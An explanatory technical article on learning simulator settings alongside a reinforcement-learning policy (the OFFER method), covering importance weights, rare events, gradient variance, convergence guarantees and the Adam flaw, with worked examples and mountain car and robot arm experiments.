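# Learning simulator settings alongside a policy: lower gradient variance, and the risk of a test environment that flatters the agent

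## Why change a simulator while an agent is learning in it?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Where real trials are expensive or dangerous, as with robots and aircraft, engineers run them in a simulator. They usually make the simulator as realistic as they can and keep its settings fixed throughout training. A smaller family of methods changes the settings during training so that the agent more often meets the situations that matter most to its performance, then corrects mathematically for the change. *OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) calls this off-environment reinforcement learning, meaning that the agent learns about one environment from experience gathered in another.

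### The agent, the simulator and the wind

A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. Training adjusts the policy's parameters, written θ, which in a neural network are often many thousands of numbers. An episode is one complete run of the task, and the return is the total reward the agent collects during it. The same policy earns different returns in different episodes because chance affects the environment and often the policy's choices as well. Training therefore aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average over all possible episodes.

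Some of that chance enters through environment variables, such as wind, friction or ice. *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Paul, Osborne and Whiteson, 2018) defines these as features that the agent cannot observe, that chance determines in the physical world, and that a user can set in a simulator. Its examples include wind around a helicopter and a localisation error that leaves a robot much nearer to an obstacle than it expects. Ciosek and Whiteson use the term a little more loosely, and in one of their tests the agent can observe the variable.

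Write e for the environment variables and p(e) for their true distribution, meaning how often each setting occurs where the agent will work. The quantity to maximise is then

J(θ) = Σ p(e) × R(e, θ)

where R(e, θ) is the policy's average return when the variables take the value e, and the sum runs over all possible values. For a continuous quantity such as wind speed, an integral replaces the sum.

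### Climbing with a noisy compass

The policy gradient is the direction of change in θ that increases J fastest. Training repeatedly moves θ a small step in that direction, finding the gradient again after each step. The gradient is an average over every possible episode, so it can't be computed exactly for any realistic task. The training program runs a batch of episodes and estimates the gradient from them.

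REINFORCE, a simple and long-established recipe, gets one estimate from each episode:

g = Σ ∇ log π(a | s) × (reward collected from that step onwards)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and the sum runs over the steps of the episode. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in θ that would make the chosen action more likely. Multiplying it by the reward that followed pushes the policy strongly towards actions that preceded large rewards and away from actions that preceded large penalties. The estimated gradient is the average of g over the batch.

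Two batches from the same policy give different averages, and the gradient variance measures how widely these estimates of the gradient scatter. If the scatter is large compared with the gradient itself, many steps go in a useless direction and some make the policy worse. Engineers can take smaller steps or use larger batches, but both require more simulator time. Halving the typical error of an average takes four times as many episodes. Simulated trials are cheaper than physical ones, but as Ciosek and Whiteson point out, each can still require considerable computation.

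### What a rare gust does to the estimate

Suppose the agent is learning to fly a helicopter. The wind is ordinary on nearly every flight, and the policy gets a little better at holding the helicopter's position. An unusual wind blows on one flight in a hundred, and the helicopter crashes if it responds in the ordinary way. A crash reduces the reward so much that avoiding it raises the expected return more than any improvement to ordinary flying would. Ciosek and Whiteson call such a case a significant rare event.

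In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) count a set of states as a rare-event set only if the environment can force the agent into it, the agent's actions cannot lead there, and leaving it out of the calculation would greatly change the expected return from at least one state. Their examples include a failed link in a computer network and a gust that rolls over a robot on rough ground. An unusual event that hardly affects the return can stay rare in the simulator without harm.

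Ordinary training handles significant rare events badly for two related reasons. The wind adds variance to the gradient estimate, beyond what the policy and the rest of the environment already produce. A batch may also contain no dangerous wind, so the estimate carries no information about it. Paul and colleagues warn that training can then converge to a highly suboptimal policy. *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control (2016)* adds that plain sampling often requires testing each policy in prohibitively many scenarios.

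In the simplest case, the goal is only to estimate the probability ε of a rare event, with a standard error of one tenth of ε. That takes about 100/ε samples (Owen, 2018, *Monte Carlo*), which is 10,000 for an event of probability 0.01 and 10¹¹ for one of probability 10⁻⁹. A policy gradient method has a harder task, because the gradient changes with every update of θ and the program must estimate it again each time.

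### Importance weights

The remedy is a statistical method called importance sampling. The simulator draws the environment variables from a proposal distribution q instead of p, and q makes the dangerous wind more common. The training program then multiplies each episode's g by the importance weight p(e)/q(e), so a wind that blows fifty times as often in the simulator as in the world gets a weight of one fiftieth.

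The weights leave the average unchanged because q cancels. Let g(e) be the average contribution to the gradient from episodes with setting e. The expected value of one weighted sample is

Σ q(e) × [p(e)/q(e)] × g(e) = Σ p(e) × g(e)

and the right-hand side is the true policy gradient, whatever q was. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. The probabilities of the agent's own actions do not appear in the weight, since the same policy flies the helicopter under both distributions and its probabilities cancel too.

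The gain can be very large. The textbook chapter *Importance sampling* gives the example of a random walk that starts at 0, drifts left by 1 per step on average, and stops when it leaves the interval from −5 to 10. The task is to estimate the probability that it leaves on the right. None of a million ordinary simulated walks did, so the estimate was zero. A million walks simulated without the leftward drift, and weighted to correct for the change, gave an estimate of (6.74 ± 0.33) × 10⁻¹⁰.

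The cancellation works only if the proposal q(e) is non-zero wherever p(e) × g(e) is non-zero, because no weight can restore a setting that the simulator never produces. Owen recommends a stricter rule as a "safe harbour", which is that q should be positive wherever p is positive. This works for every possible g. The stricter rule is better for training because g changes as θ changes, so a wind that doesn't affect the current policy may cause a later one to crash. Ciosek and Whiteson's proof that their method converges assumes that the proposal is non-zero everywhere. Frank and colleagues' algorithm enforces the rule by keeping the simulated probability of a rare event between a small number δ and 1 − δ.

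A value of q just above zero satisfies the condition but can still ruin the estimate, because the few samples drawn there get enormous weights. Making the important event common doesn't by itself prevent this. Owen illustrates the problem by estimating the chance that a software project of ten tasks, each of random length, takes more than 70 days. He first made every task four times as long on average and ran 10,000 simulations. One of them carried 43% of the total weight, and the whole sample was worth about five equally weighted runs. He then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 runs of this version, importance sampling reduced the variance by a factor of about 1,200.

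### One example in full

Let θ be a single number, so that the gradient is a single number as well. The dangerous wind has probability 0.01 and an episode flown in it contributes 1000 to the gradient. An ordinary episode has probability 0.99 and contributes 1. The true gradient is

0.01 × 1000 + 0.99 × 1 = 10.99

and ten of those 10.99 units come from the rare wind.

Under ordinary sampling, a batch of 100 episodes misses the rare wind with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Every sample in such a batch equals 1, so the estimate is 1, when the correct value is 10.99. An engineer who checked the scatter of the samples would find none, and so would have no warning of the error. Another 37% of batches contain exactly one rare episode and happen to give the correct value. With two rare episodes, the estimate is 20.98.

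Now let the simulator produce the rare wind with probability q. A rare episode gets the weight 0.01/q and an ordinary one 0.99/(1 − q). The variance of one weighted sample is its mean square minus the square of its mean:

variance = (0.01 × 1000)²/q + (0.99 × 1)²/(1 − q) − 10.99²
= 100/q + 0.9801/(1 − q) − 120.78

The table gives the result for several values of q. Its last column is the number of episodes needed to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the true gradient.

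| q for the rare wind | Weighted rare sample | Weighted ordinary sample | Variance of one sample | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (as in the world) | 1000 | 1 | about 9,880 | about 8,200 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 1.98 | 81 | 68 |
| 0.8 | 12.5 | 4.95 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.91 | 10.99 | 10.99 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 10.1 | 99 | 78 | 65 |

Raising q from 0.01 to 0.5 removes more than 99% of the variance, so even a rough guess at the best q is useful. At q = 10/10.99 (about 0.91), the two kinds of episode give the same weighted value, so a single sample is enough. Above that, ordinary episodes become the rare ones and the variance rises again.

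Setting q = 1 shows why the condition on q matters. Every episode then has the dangerous wind, and every weighted sample equals 0.01 × 1000 = 10. The variance is zero, but the estimate is wrong because it omits the 0.99 contributed by ordinary flying. Low variance is evidence of a good estimate only when q covers every condition that contributes to the true value.

### The best proposal in general

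The value 0.91 is the rare wind's share of the total, 10 out of 10.99, and the same rule holds for any number of settings. Write μ for the true gradient, still a single number. The variance of one weighted sample is

Σ p(e)² g(e)² / q(e) − μ²

Only the first term depends on q. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz, or equally Jensen's) states that the average of a square is never less than the square of the average. Applied to the quantity p(e)|g(e)|/q(e), averaged under q, it gives

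Σ p(e)² g(e)² / q(e) ≥ ( Σ p(e) |g(e)| )²

The right-hand side does not contain q, so no proposal can get below it. The two sides are equal exactly when p(e)|g(e)|/q(e) is the same for every e. The best proposal is therefore proportional to p(e) × |g(e)|, which is how often the setting occurs times the size of its contribution.

Frank and colleagues derived a solution of the same form for a related problem, estimating the value of a fixed policy. The ideal simulated frequency of rare events equals the share of the policy's value that comes through them. They tested this on a simulated telecommunications network linking ten cities, where at least one link failed on about 0.9% of days. Their algorithm settled on a simulated failure rate of 15.5%. Its value estimates converged quickly, while those of a standard method varied widely and converged slowly to the same value.

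The absolute value in the rule matters when contributions have opposite signs. Suppose ordinary flights contribute −1 instead of 1, so that the true gradient is 9.01. The best q is still 0.91, but the weighted samples are now +10.99 and −10.99, and the lowest possible variance is 39.6. For a policy with many parameters, the gradient is a vector. LLorente and Martino (2025), in *Optimality in importance sampling*, show that to minimise the sum of the variances of its components, |g(e)| should be replaced by the vector's length. Zero variance then requires every contribution to point in the same direction, which is unlikely for a neural network.

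To set q to 10/10.99, an engineer must already know 10.99, the value being estimated. Llorente and Martino note that a program can still evaluate the product of p and |g| at sampled points without knowing its total, so it can use those samples to improve the proposal for the next ones.

The best proposal also changes as the agent learns. Suppose training has taught the helicopter to handle most of the dangerous wind, and the contribution of a rare episode has fallen from 1000 to 50. The rare share of the gradient is now 0.5 out of 1.49, and the best q has dropped from 0.91 to about 0.34. Keeping q at 0.91 would give a variance of about 9 per sample, against a true gradient of 1.49. Even a setting that was well chosen at the start can become a poor one, which is why it helps to keep adjusting the simulator during training, as OFFER does by learning the proposal's parameters ψ alongside θ.

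### Why some noise always remains

The example assumed that every flight through the same wind contributes exactly the same amount. Real episodes do not behave so neatly. The policy picks some actions at random, the air is turbulent, and one helicopter recovers where another crashes. Let s(e) be the standard deviation of the contribution among episodes that share the setting e. The variance of one weighted sample becomes

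Σ p(e)² [ g(e)² + s(e)² ] / q(e) − μ²

Since q(e) is at most 1, the new part, Σ p(e)² s(e)² / q(e), cannot fall below Σ p(e)² s(e)², so no choice of q removes it. *Optimality in Noisy Importance Sampling (2022)* reaches this conclusion for noisy evaluations in general, and LLorente and Martino list reinforcement learning among the cases.

With noise of this kind, the best proposal is proportional to p(e) × √(g(e)² + s(e)²). Settings with erratic outcomes should be sampled more often than their average contribution would suggest, even if that average is zero. If the rare wind in the example has a standard deviation of 500 and ordinary flights have one of 1, the best q shifts slightly, from 0.91 to 0.89, and the lowest variance rises from zero to about 37. Ordinary sampling would give a variance of about 12,400, so changing how often each setting is sampled still reduces it more than three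 hundredfold. The remaining variance comes from noise within each kind of weather, which changing how often each kind occurs cannot eliminate.

### Who controls the wind

In the simulator, the user controls the environment variables and may choose any q that meets the condition above. After deployment, neither the agent nor its makers control them, and the wind follows p whichever q was used in training. Ciosek and Whiteson state the same restriction in their problem setup. The goal is therefore expected return in the world, under p, and sampling from q is only a way to estimate the gradient of that goal with fewer episodes.

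Frequent simulated storms therefore need not make the agent overly cautious. Much work on safe reinforcement learning changes the objective so that the agent avoids risk. Ciosek and Whiteson keep the ordinary objective, which weights the penalty for a crash by the crash's true probability, and alter the simulator only so that the agent learns about crashes sooner.

The weights can do this only if p is right. Paul and colleagues assume a known distribution over the environment variables, and Frank and colleagues assume a known probability for the rare event. If the dangerous wind blows on 2% of flights but the engineer enters 1%, the weighted estimate converges to 10.99 when the correct gradient is 20.98, and a better q only makes it converge to the wrong value faster. The weights also don't correct errors in the simulator's physics. If the simulator gets the effect of a gust wrong, the agent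 will learn the wrong response to it, however often gusts occur.

Leaving out the weights is a different kind of mistake because it changes the goal by replacing p with q. At q = 0.5, the unweighted average in the example is 500.5, which is the correct gradient for a world where the dangerous wind blows on half of all flights.

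## How does OFFER learn the simulator's settings and the policy together?

OFFER learns the proposal from the same episodes it uses to improve the policy. It can do this for any environment variables whose simulated distribution has adjustable parameters ψ. An algorithm published nine years earlier had already done this in a simpler case, with one known event and a fixed policy.

### A single known event

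Frank and colleagues model a world that follows one of two sets of rules at each step. Usually the next state depends on the current state and the agent's action. With a small probability ε, the rare event occurs instead, and the agent's action does not affect the next state. In the simulator, the user can change only this probability, replacing ε with ε̂. The algorithm works without being given either set of rules.

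OFFER needs three things in advance: a list of the states that count as rare events, the true probability ε of such an event, and a simulator that can produce the event at any chosen rate ε̂. The importance weights are then easy to compute. A step on which the event occurs gets the weight ε/ε̂, and any other step gets (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂).

The algorithm estimates the value of each state, meaning the reward that a fixed policy can expect to collect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. It uses temporal-difference learning. After each step, it moves the estimate for the state just left towards a target, which is the reward received plus the estimated value of the next state. Here it multiplies the target by the weight first. It also keeps two running averages for each state: T, the part of the value that comes through the rare event, and U, the part that comes through ordinary steps.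 It then sets the simulated rate to

ε̂ = |T| / (|T| + |U|)

which is the current estimate of the event's share of the value, and therefore of the rate that minimises variance. The rate starts at one half, so the event is common from the first episode, and fixed limits keep it away from 0 and 1.

Frank and colleagues proved that the value estimates converge to the true values with probability 1. The proof requires learning rates that shrink in the usual way and a world that doesn't split into separate groups of states that the agent can't leave. The simulated rate converges to the best rate whenever the best rate lies between the limits. For problems with too many states to list, the algorithm represents the value as a weighted sum of features and reaches the same estimates as ordinary temporal-difference learning.

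Besides the telecommunications network, they tested the algorithm on small random worlds with ten ordinary states and one rare state of probability 0.001. They gave ordinary temporal-difference learning 2,300 simulated steps for every step of their own algorithm, but temporal-difference learning still did worse over 70 runs. Their algorithm controlled only one well-chosen rate, yet it nearly matched an older algorithm that was given every transition probability and could change any of them.

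All of this concerned a fixed policy. In a 2009 master's thesis, Frank added the method to SARSA, a standard algorithm that improves the policy as it learns, and had the agent design the ten-city network itself. Adjusting the failure rate made almost no difference to the results. The agent began by building far more links than it needed and later removed the surplus. In a densely linked network a broken link loses no traffic, so link failures hardly affected the return for most of the training. Which events are significant therefore depends on the policy, and an engineer who lists them before training has to guess what policies the agent will learn.

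### Learning which events matter

Ciosek and Whiteson removed the need for the list. Their example is a helicopter that becomes unstable in a tornado. An engineer may know this but not whether tornadoes matter for telling good policies from bad ones, which simulator settings produce a tornado, or how often the simulator should produce one. OFFER searches over ψ for settings that reduce the variance of the gradient, so tornadoes become common only if simulating them reduces that variance.

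In exchange, OFFER needs more information about probabilities. In its general form, the settings can affect the starting state and every later transition, so the weight of an episode is a product with one factor for each:

w = [p(s₁) / q(s₁)] × Π [p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) / q(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)]

The program must be able to evaluate these probabilities under both the true and the altered simulator, a requirement that Paul and colleagues later cited as a drawback. In the simplest case, the simulator draws the wind once at the start of an episode and changes nothing else, so every other factor equals 1 and the weight is p(e)/q(e), as before.

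Training repeats three operations:

1. Run one episode with the current policy and the current proposal.
2. Compute the weighted policy gradient from that episode and use it to change θ.
3. Use the same episode to change ψ, so that later gradient estimates scatter less.

Ciosek and Whiteson call the change to θ the primary optimisation and the change to ψ the secondary optimisation. The names "policy step" and "simulator step" are easier to tell apart.

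### The policy step and the problem of reward scales

The policy step starts from w × g, where g is the REINFORCE estimate from the episode. OFFER can also use an actor-critic method, which replaces the observed rewards in g with estimates from a learned value function. Ciosek and Whiteson argue that simply adding a small multiple α of w × g to θ works badly when rare events are significant, even if the weights are correct.

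If two tasks are identical except that every reward in one is a thousand times larger, the best policy is the same in both, but the gradient is also a thousand times larger in that task, so the two need different learning rates. A significant rare event can create the same conflict within a single task, because some of the policy's parameters may affect only flights in dangerous wind, where the penalties are huge, while others affect only ordinary flights. Ciosek and Whiteson remark in an earlier workshop paper, *Off-Environment RL with Rare Events*, that this difference in scale is what makes the rare event significant.

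A calculation shows how bad the conflict can be. Suppose one parameter controls flying in dangerous wind and another controls ordinary flying, and each adds k/2 times its squared distance from its best value to the expected penalty. With the probabilities and scales of the earlier example, k is 0.01 × 1000 = 10 for the dangerous-wind parameter and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for the ordinary one. A gradient step of size α multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − αk. With α = 0.1, the dangerous-wind parameter reaches its best value in one step, but the ordinary parameter still has 90% of its distance to go. With α = 1, the ordinary parameter is almost at its best value after one step, but the dangerous-wind parameter overshoots and ends up nine times as far from its best value as it started.

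Newton's method avoids this by dividing each step by the curvature, which is k in the example. OFFER uses a version in which parameter i changes by

Δθᵢ = α × (w × gᵢ) / hᵢ

where hᵢ is a running average of curvature estimates from all the episodes so far. Each estimate has the same form as the policy gradient, with second derivatives of log π in place of first derivatives. If the rewards behind a parameter are a thousand times larger, both gᵢ and hᵢ grow a thousandfold and the step stays the same.

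The full version of Newton's method requires inverting a matrix with an entry for every pair of parameters. OFFER keeps only the diagonal, one number per parameter, so a step takes about as much computation as ordinary gradient ascent. Spall (2000), in *Adaptive Stochastic Approximation by the Simultaneous Perturbation Method*, suggests the same simplification for very large problems, because a diagonal matrix still captures large differences in scale. Spall also warns that an averaged curvature estimate can have the wrong sign in some directions, especially early in training, and advises replacing it with a nearby matrix that does not. OFFER assumes that every hᵢ is positive, and a negative one would move its parameter in the wrong direction.

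### The simulator step

The simulator step is meant to reduce the variance of the weighted gradient. This gradient has one component for each policy parameter, and OFFER minimises the sum of the components' variances, which is the trace of their covariance matrix. Ciosek and Whiteson chose the plain sum because they saw no reason in advance to treat one component as more important than another.

Write V(ψ) for this sum, and |g|² for the squared length of an episode's gradient. Then

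V(ψ) = E_q[ w² |g|² ] − |∇J|²

where E_q is the average over episodes from the proposal. The second term is the squared length of the true gradient. It does not depend on ψ, because the weighted estimate has the same mean under every permitted proposal, so only the average of w²|g|² matters. Let m(e) be the mean of |g|² among episodes with setting e. Since w = p/q, the average is

E_q[ w² |g|² ] = Σ q(e) × [p(e)²/q(e)²] × m(e) = Σ p(e)² m(e) / q(e)

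Now only 1/q(e) depends on ψ. Its derivative is −∇q/q², and ∇q/q is the same as ∇ log q. Therefore

∇V = −Σ [p(e)² m(e) / q(e)²] × ∇q(e)
= −Σ q(e) × [p(e)/q(e)]² × m(e) × ∇ log q(e)
= −E_q[ w² |g|² ∇ log q(e) ]

with all derivatives taken with respect to ψ. In words, the gradient of the variance is minus the average of the squared weight, times the squared length of the policy gradient, times the direction in ψ that makes the sampled setting more likely. When the settings act throughout the episode, the same formula holds with the probability of the whole episode in place of q(e).

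To reduce the variance, the program moves ψ against this gradient, so the two minus signs cancel. Each episode then moves ψ in the direction that makes that episode's setting more likely, weighted by w²|g|². The formula has the same form as REINFORCE, with the choice of weather in place of the choice of action and the squared length of the weighted gradient in place of the reward.

In the helicopter example from the first section, a rare episode contributes 1000 to the gradient, an ordinary one contributes 1, and ψ is the simulated probability q of the dangerous wind. The table gives the estimate of ∇V from each kind of episode. A negative estimate raises q and a positive one lowers it.

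| Current q | Estimate from a rare episode | Estimate from an ordinary episode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (as in the world) | −100,000,000 | +1.01 | about −1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | −800 | +7.84 | −396 |
| 0.91 | −133 | +1,341 | 0 |
| 0.99 | −103 | +980,100 | about +9,700 |

The average estimate is zero when q is 0.91, the value given by the best-proposal rule, and on either side it pushes q back towards that value. Individual estimates vary far more. If training starts from the true distribution, 99 episodes out of 100 push q slightly down, and the other pushes it up a hundred million times as hard. The simulator step therefore starts with the problem it is meant to solve, because the estimates don't show that the dangerous wind matters until that wind occurs. Frank and colleagues avoid this by starting the rate at one half, but that requires knowing which event to make common.

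Because each estimate of ∇V comes from a single episode, Ciosek and Whiteson smooth the estimates with the Adam optimiser, which divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. They considered using Adam for θ too, but that would have complicated the objective. Once hᵢ has settled, the step for each policy parameter is its gradient component times a fixed number, so reducing the variance of the component also reduces the variance of the step. With Adam, the divisor would change with the gradients, so the step would no longer be a fixed multiple of the component.

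The relation holds for each parameter separately but not for the sum. V(ψ) adds up the variances before the division by hᵢ, so parameters tied to large rewards dominate it. In the two-parameter example, with both parameters equally far from their best values, minimising V(ψ) gives q = 0.91, while minimising the summed variance of the policy's actual steps gives q = 0.5. Weighting each variance by how much it reduces the expected return gives a best q of about 0.76. All three values are far better than 0.01, but they divide the simulator's time differently between dangerous and ordinary wind. Paul and colleagues likewise object that the proposal with the least gradient variance may not train the policy best.

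### Why a moving proposal does not mislead the policy

Since ψ changes after every episode, OFFER estimates each gradient in a slightly different simulator. The estimates are still correct on average, provided the weight for each episode uses the q that produced it. OFFER ensures this by setting ψ before the episode starts, computing the weight with that ψ, and changing ψ only after it has updated θ. For any fixed ψ that satisfies the usual condition, q cancels as it did in the first section.

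Past episodes influence which simulator comes next, but the next estimate has zero expected error whichever simulator is used. Methods of this type need this property to converge, and Ciosek and Whiteson's proof uses it to apply a theorem by Spall.

### What the convergence proof guarantees

The theorem states that θ converges with probability 1 to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change can improve. It rests on nine assumptions. Several are standard for this kind of result:

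- The learning rates shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. The sum of their squares is finite.
- Near the local optimum, the objective is convex (bowl-shaped) and its third derivative is bounded. The paper uses the language of minimisation here, so the objective is best read as an expected penalty.
- Training stays inside that bowl-shaped region throughout.
- If the method uses a learned value function, its form is compatible with that of the policy, so that it doesn't bias the gradient.

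The theorem makes the strong assumption that training never leaves the region. It therefore covers only the last part of training, when the policy is already near a good solution.

The other four assumptions concern the weights and the curvature. The proposal must be non-zero everywhere, and every hᵢ must be positive. For both the gradient estimate and the inverse of the curvature, the average of a power slightly higher than the square must stay bounded, which keeps them from varying too wildly.

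The listed conditions do not require ψ to be good, or even to improve. Ciosek and Whiteson point out that the result holds for any proposal that meets them, so a poor choice of ψ slows learning but does not change the policy it converges to. This is because q does not appear in J(θ) and so does not affect where the true gradient is zero.

A bad enough ψ can still break the conditions. If the simulator step pushed q for the dangerous wind towards zero, the weights would grow so large that the gradient estimates would no longer be bounded in the required sense. Frank and colleagues' lower limit on the event rate prevents this. OFFER's published algorithm has no such limit, so adding one would be wise.

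### A flaw in the guarantee for ψ

Ciosek and Whiteson also state that ψ converges to a local minimum of the variance. They argue that once θ has settled, the variance is a fixed function of ψ, so the convergence theorem for Adam applies. That theorem is wrong. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, found the error in its proof and gave simple problems on which Adam fails.

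In one of them, Adam chooses a number x between −1 and 1 to minimise a sequence of losses. Every third loss is Cx, with C greater than 2, and the other two are −x. Over three steps the losses add up to (C − 2)x, so the best choice is x = −1. With certain settings, Adam goes to x = +1, the worst choice. The large gradient points the right way, but Adam divides it by a number that the same gradient has just increased. The two small gradients in the wrong direction are divided by smaller numbers, so their combined effect is larger.

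Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, have since shown that no fixed choice of Adam's two decay rates prevents this. For any choice, a sequence of losses with slopes of slightly more than 2, then −1, then −1 makes Adam converge to the wrong end. The same happens when the losses come in random order and the large slope appears a third of the time.

The top row of the table above has the same pattern, with many small pushes in the wrong direction and an occasional huge one in the right direction. Whether this causes trouble depends on how rare the event is relative to the number of episodes Adam averages over. With the usual decay rate of 0.999, the average of squared gradients covers roughly the last thousand episodes. An event of probability 0.01 occurs about ten times in that span, so the divisor stays large and the ordinary episodes hardly move ψ. If the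 event came once in 100,000 episodes, the divisor would shrink between occurrences, and tens of thousands of ordinary episodes could then push the simulated rate further down.

Reddi and colleagues proposed a fix, AMSGrad, which divides by the largest running average so far instead of the current one. They proved that it converges on convex problems with bounded gradients if one of the decay rates changes over time. The flaw doesn't affect the result for θ, because that part of the proof uses Spall's theorem and allows any ψ within the stated conditions.

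### Mountain car with a rare landscape

Ciosek and Whiteson tested OFFER on three versions of the standard mountain car task and on a simulated robot arm, averaging each result over 48 runs. They scored the policies in the original environment, with rare events at their true frequency. The comparison method used only OFFER's policy step, including the division by curvature, and sampled from the true distribution. Any difference between the two methods' results therefore comes from changing the simulator.

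In mountain car, an underpowered car sits in a valley and must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. Ciosek and Whiteson added a rare event that occurs with probability 0.01 per episode. The event shifts the landscape to the right, which changes when the car should drive forwards or backwards, and multiplies all penalties by 1000. In the basic setup, ψ is a single number, the event's probability in the simulator.

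They first let the agent see whether the event had occurred and gave the policy separate parameters for the two landscapes. The ordinary method made almost no progress on the overall penalty. It improved in ordinary episodes, which supplied nearly all its data but account for little of the expected penalty. OFFER raised the event's probability to about 0.8 and did far better overall. It improved more slowly in ordinary episodes, as one would expect when only a fifth of its simulated episodes were ordinary and nothing learned in one landscape carried over to the other.

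In another version the event was hidden and the policy had to use the same parameters in both landscapes, so the agent needed a single way of driving that balanced the two. The right balance depends on how common the event really is and how large its penalties are. This is a harder test of the weights, because an agent trained without them, mostly on episodes with the rare event, would strike the wrong balance. OFFER raised the event's probability to about 0.9 and again clearly beat the ordinary method. It started more slowly on ordinary episodes but soon caught up. Ciosek and Whiteson attribute this to the similarity of the two landscapes, which let the agent use what it learned in one to drive in the other through the shared parameters.

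The learned rates are plausible, since the variance-minimising rate would be 0.91 if the gradient contributions were in the same proportion as the penalties. But the experiments do not show how much of the benefit came from learning the rate. In the first section's calculation, raising q from 0.01 to 0.5 removed more than 99% of the variance. The paper does not report a comparison with a simulator fixed at 0.5, which would have shown whether learning the rate added much to that reduction.

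### Several settings at once, and a wall

The third version of mountain car is closer to the case OFFER was designed for, where no single setting is labelled as the rare event. ψ has four components. Two control the probabilities of separate triggers, and the rare event occurs only when both triggers occur, so making only one of them common would achieve little. The other two control slippery and jittery conditions, which affect the car much less.

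OFFER learned to make both triggers common and again did better than ordinary sampling. Its probabilities for slippery and jittery conditions differed from run to run. This is what we would expect if those settings had little effect on gradient variance, because the simulator step adjusts settings to reduce that variance. A setting's learned value is therefore not by itself evidence that the setting matters. For example, an engineer who found slippery conditions at 70% in one run could not conclude that slipping was an important danger.

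The robot arm has three joints. At each step the agent can move each joint by up to 30% of its range, and it receives a penalty proportional to the distance between the end of the arm and a target. It also receives a large penalty for hitting a wall, which is usually far away but occasionally close. OFFER learned a policy that avoids the wall even when it is close, while the ordinary method failed to solve the task.

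These problems are small by robotics standards, and each was built around a significant rare event. They show that the two steps can work together in practice, including when several settings jointly produce the event. They do not test how well the method works with dozens of settings or with events much rarer than one in a hundred. Ciosek and Whiteson left the helicopter, their main example, for future work.

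## What if the correction cannot be computed or is too noisy?

In the basic mountain car tests, the simulator determined once per episode whether the rare event would happen, so each episode needed only one simple ratio as its weight. Real wind, however, changes from second to second. When the altered settings act throughout an episode, the weights are harder to compute and much noisier, and even perfect weights can't help with an event the simulator has never produced. Paul and Whiteson, with different co-authors, developed two methods that train without weights. One models how the return depends on the policy and the setting, and the other searches for the settings that improve the policy fastest.

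### When the program cannot compute the weight

OFFER's general weight is a product of transition-probability ratios, one for each step. Many simulators can produce the next state but cannot report how probable it was. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) notes that researchers typically have no access to these probabilities. Paul and colleagues could not run OFFER on one of their simulated robots for this reason.

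The program can sometimes compute the correction without the full transition model. Settings drawn once per episode need only the weight p(e)/q(e). If the simulator samples at every step whether a gust blows, it can log the results, and the program then needs only the gust probabilities. The program needs the full transition model when ψ alters the physics directly, for example by making ice more slippery than it is in the world. If the physics is also deterministic, the two versions may never produce the same next state, and then no weight can correct for the difference.

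### How weights grow with episode length

The weight w of an episode is the product of its single-step ratios ρ. Under the proposal, each ρ averages 1 and so does w, but w² does not. If the steps are independent, the average of w² is the product of the averages of ρ². When ρ² averages 1.1 at each step, w² averages 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 after ten steps and 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,800 after a hundred. By a common rule of thumb, 13,800 weighted episodes of that length carry about as much information as one unweighted episode.

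If a gust has a 1% chance of blowing at each step in the world, the simulator only has to raise that to just under 11% to reach 1.1. Over a hundred steps, the simulator produces about 11 gusts, while the world produces one. Episodes with three gusts or fewer carry 98% of the total weight, but the simulator produces them only 0.4% of the time. To keep the average of w² below 10, the simulated chance could rise only to about 4%, and in longer episodes it would have to stay even closer to the true 1%. The noise in the gradient may be smaller than these figures suggest, because large contributions from windy episodes can partly offset their small weights.

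Liu and colleagues call this the curse of horizon. They study a closely related problem, in which two policies differ but the environment stays the same. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights often reduces the variance, but in general the variance still grows exponentially with episode length. They illustrate a solution with an agent on a ring of states. One policy usually moves clockwise, and the other moves anticlockwise just as often. The product of ratios becomes extremely noisy, but in the long run each policy visits all the states equally often, so the program can weight each step by the ratio for that step's action alone. In less symmetrical problems, it must also learn how often each policy visits each state.

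In *Marginalized Importance Sampling for Off-Environment Policy Evaluation*, Katdare, Jiang and Driggs-Campbell (2023) use weights of this kind to combine a simulator with recorded real-world data and estimate how well a fixed policy will work on a robot. But in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found that such weights can have more variance than the plain product for episodes of finite length, and gave conditions under which they have less.

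Another remedy is defensive sampling, which draws some episodes from the original distribution p. *Policy Gradient with Active Importance Sampling* (Papini, Manganini and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the choice of actions during training, but the arithmetic is the same for a simulator. If half the episodes come from p and half from the proposal q, the program gives each one the weight p/(½p + ½q), which can't exceed 2 however long the episode is. This limits the damage from a poor proposal, but when p and q are far apart, nearly all the episodes from q get weights close to zero, so the program learns mostly from the other half and gains little from using q.

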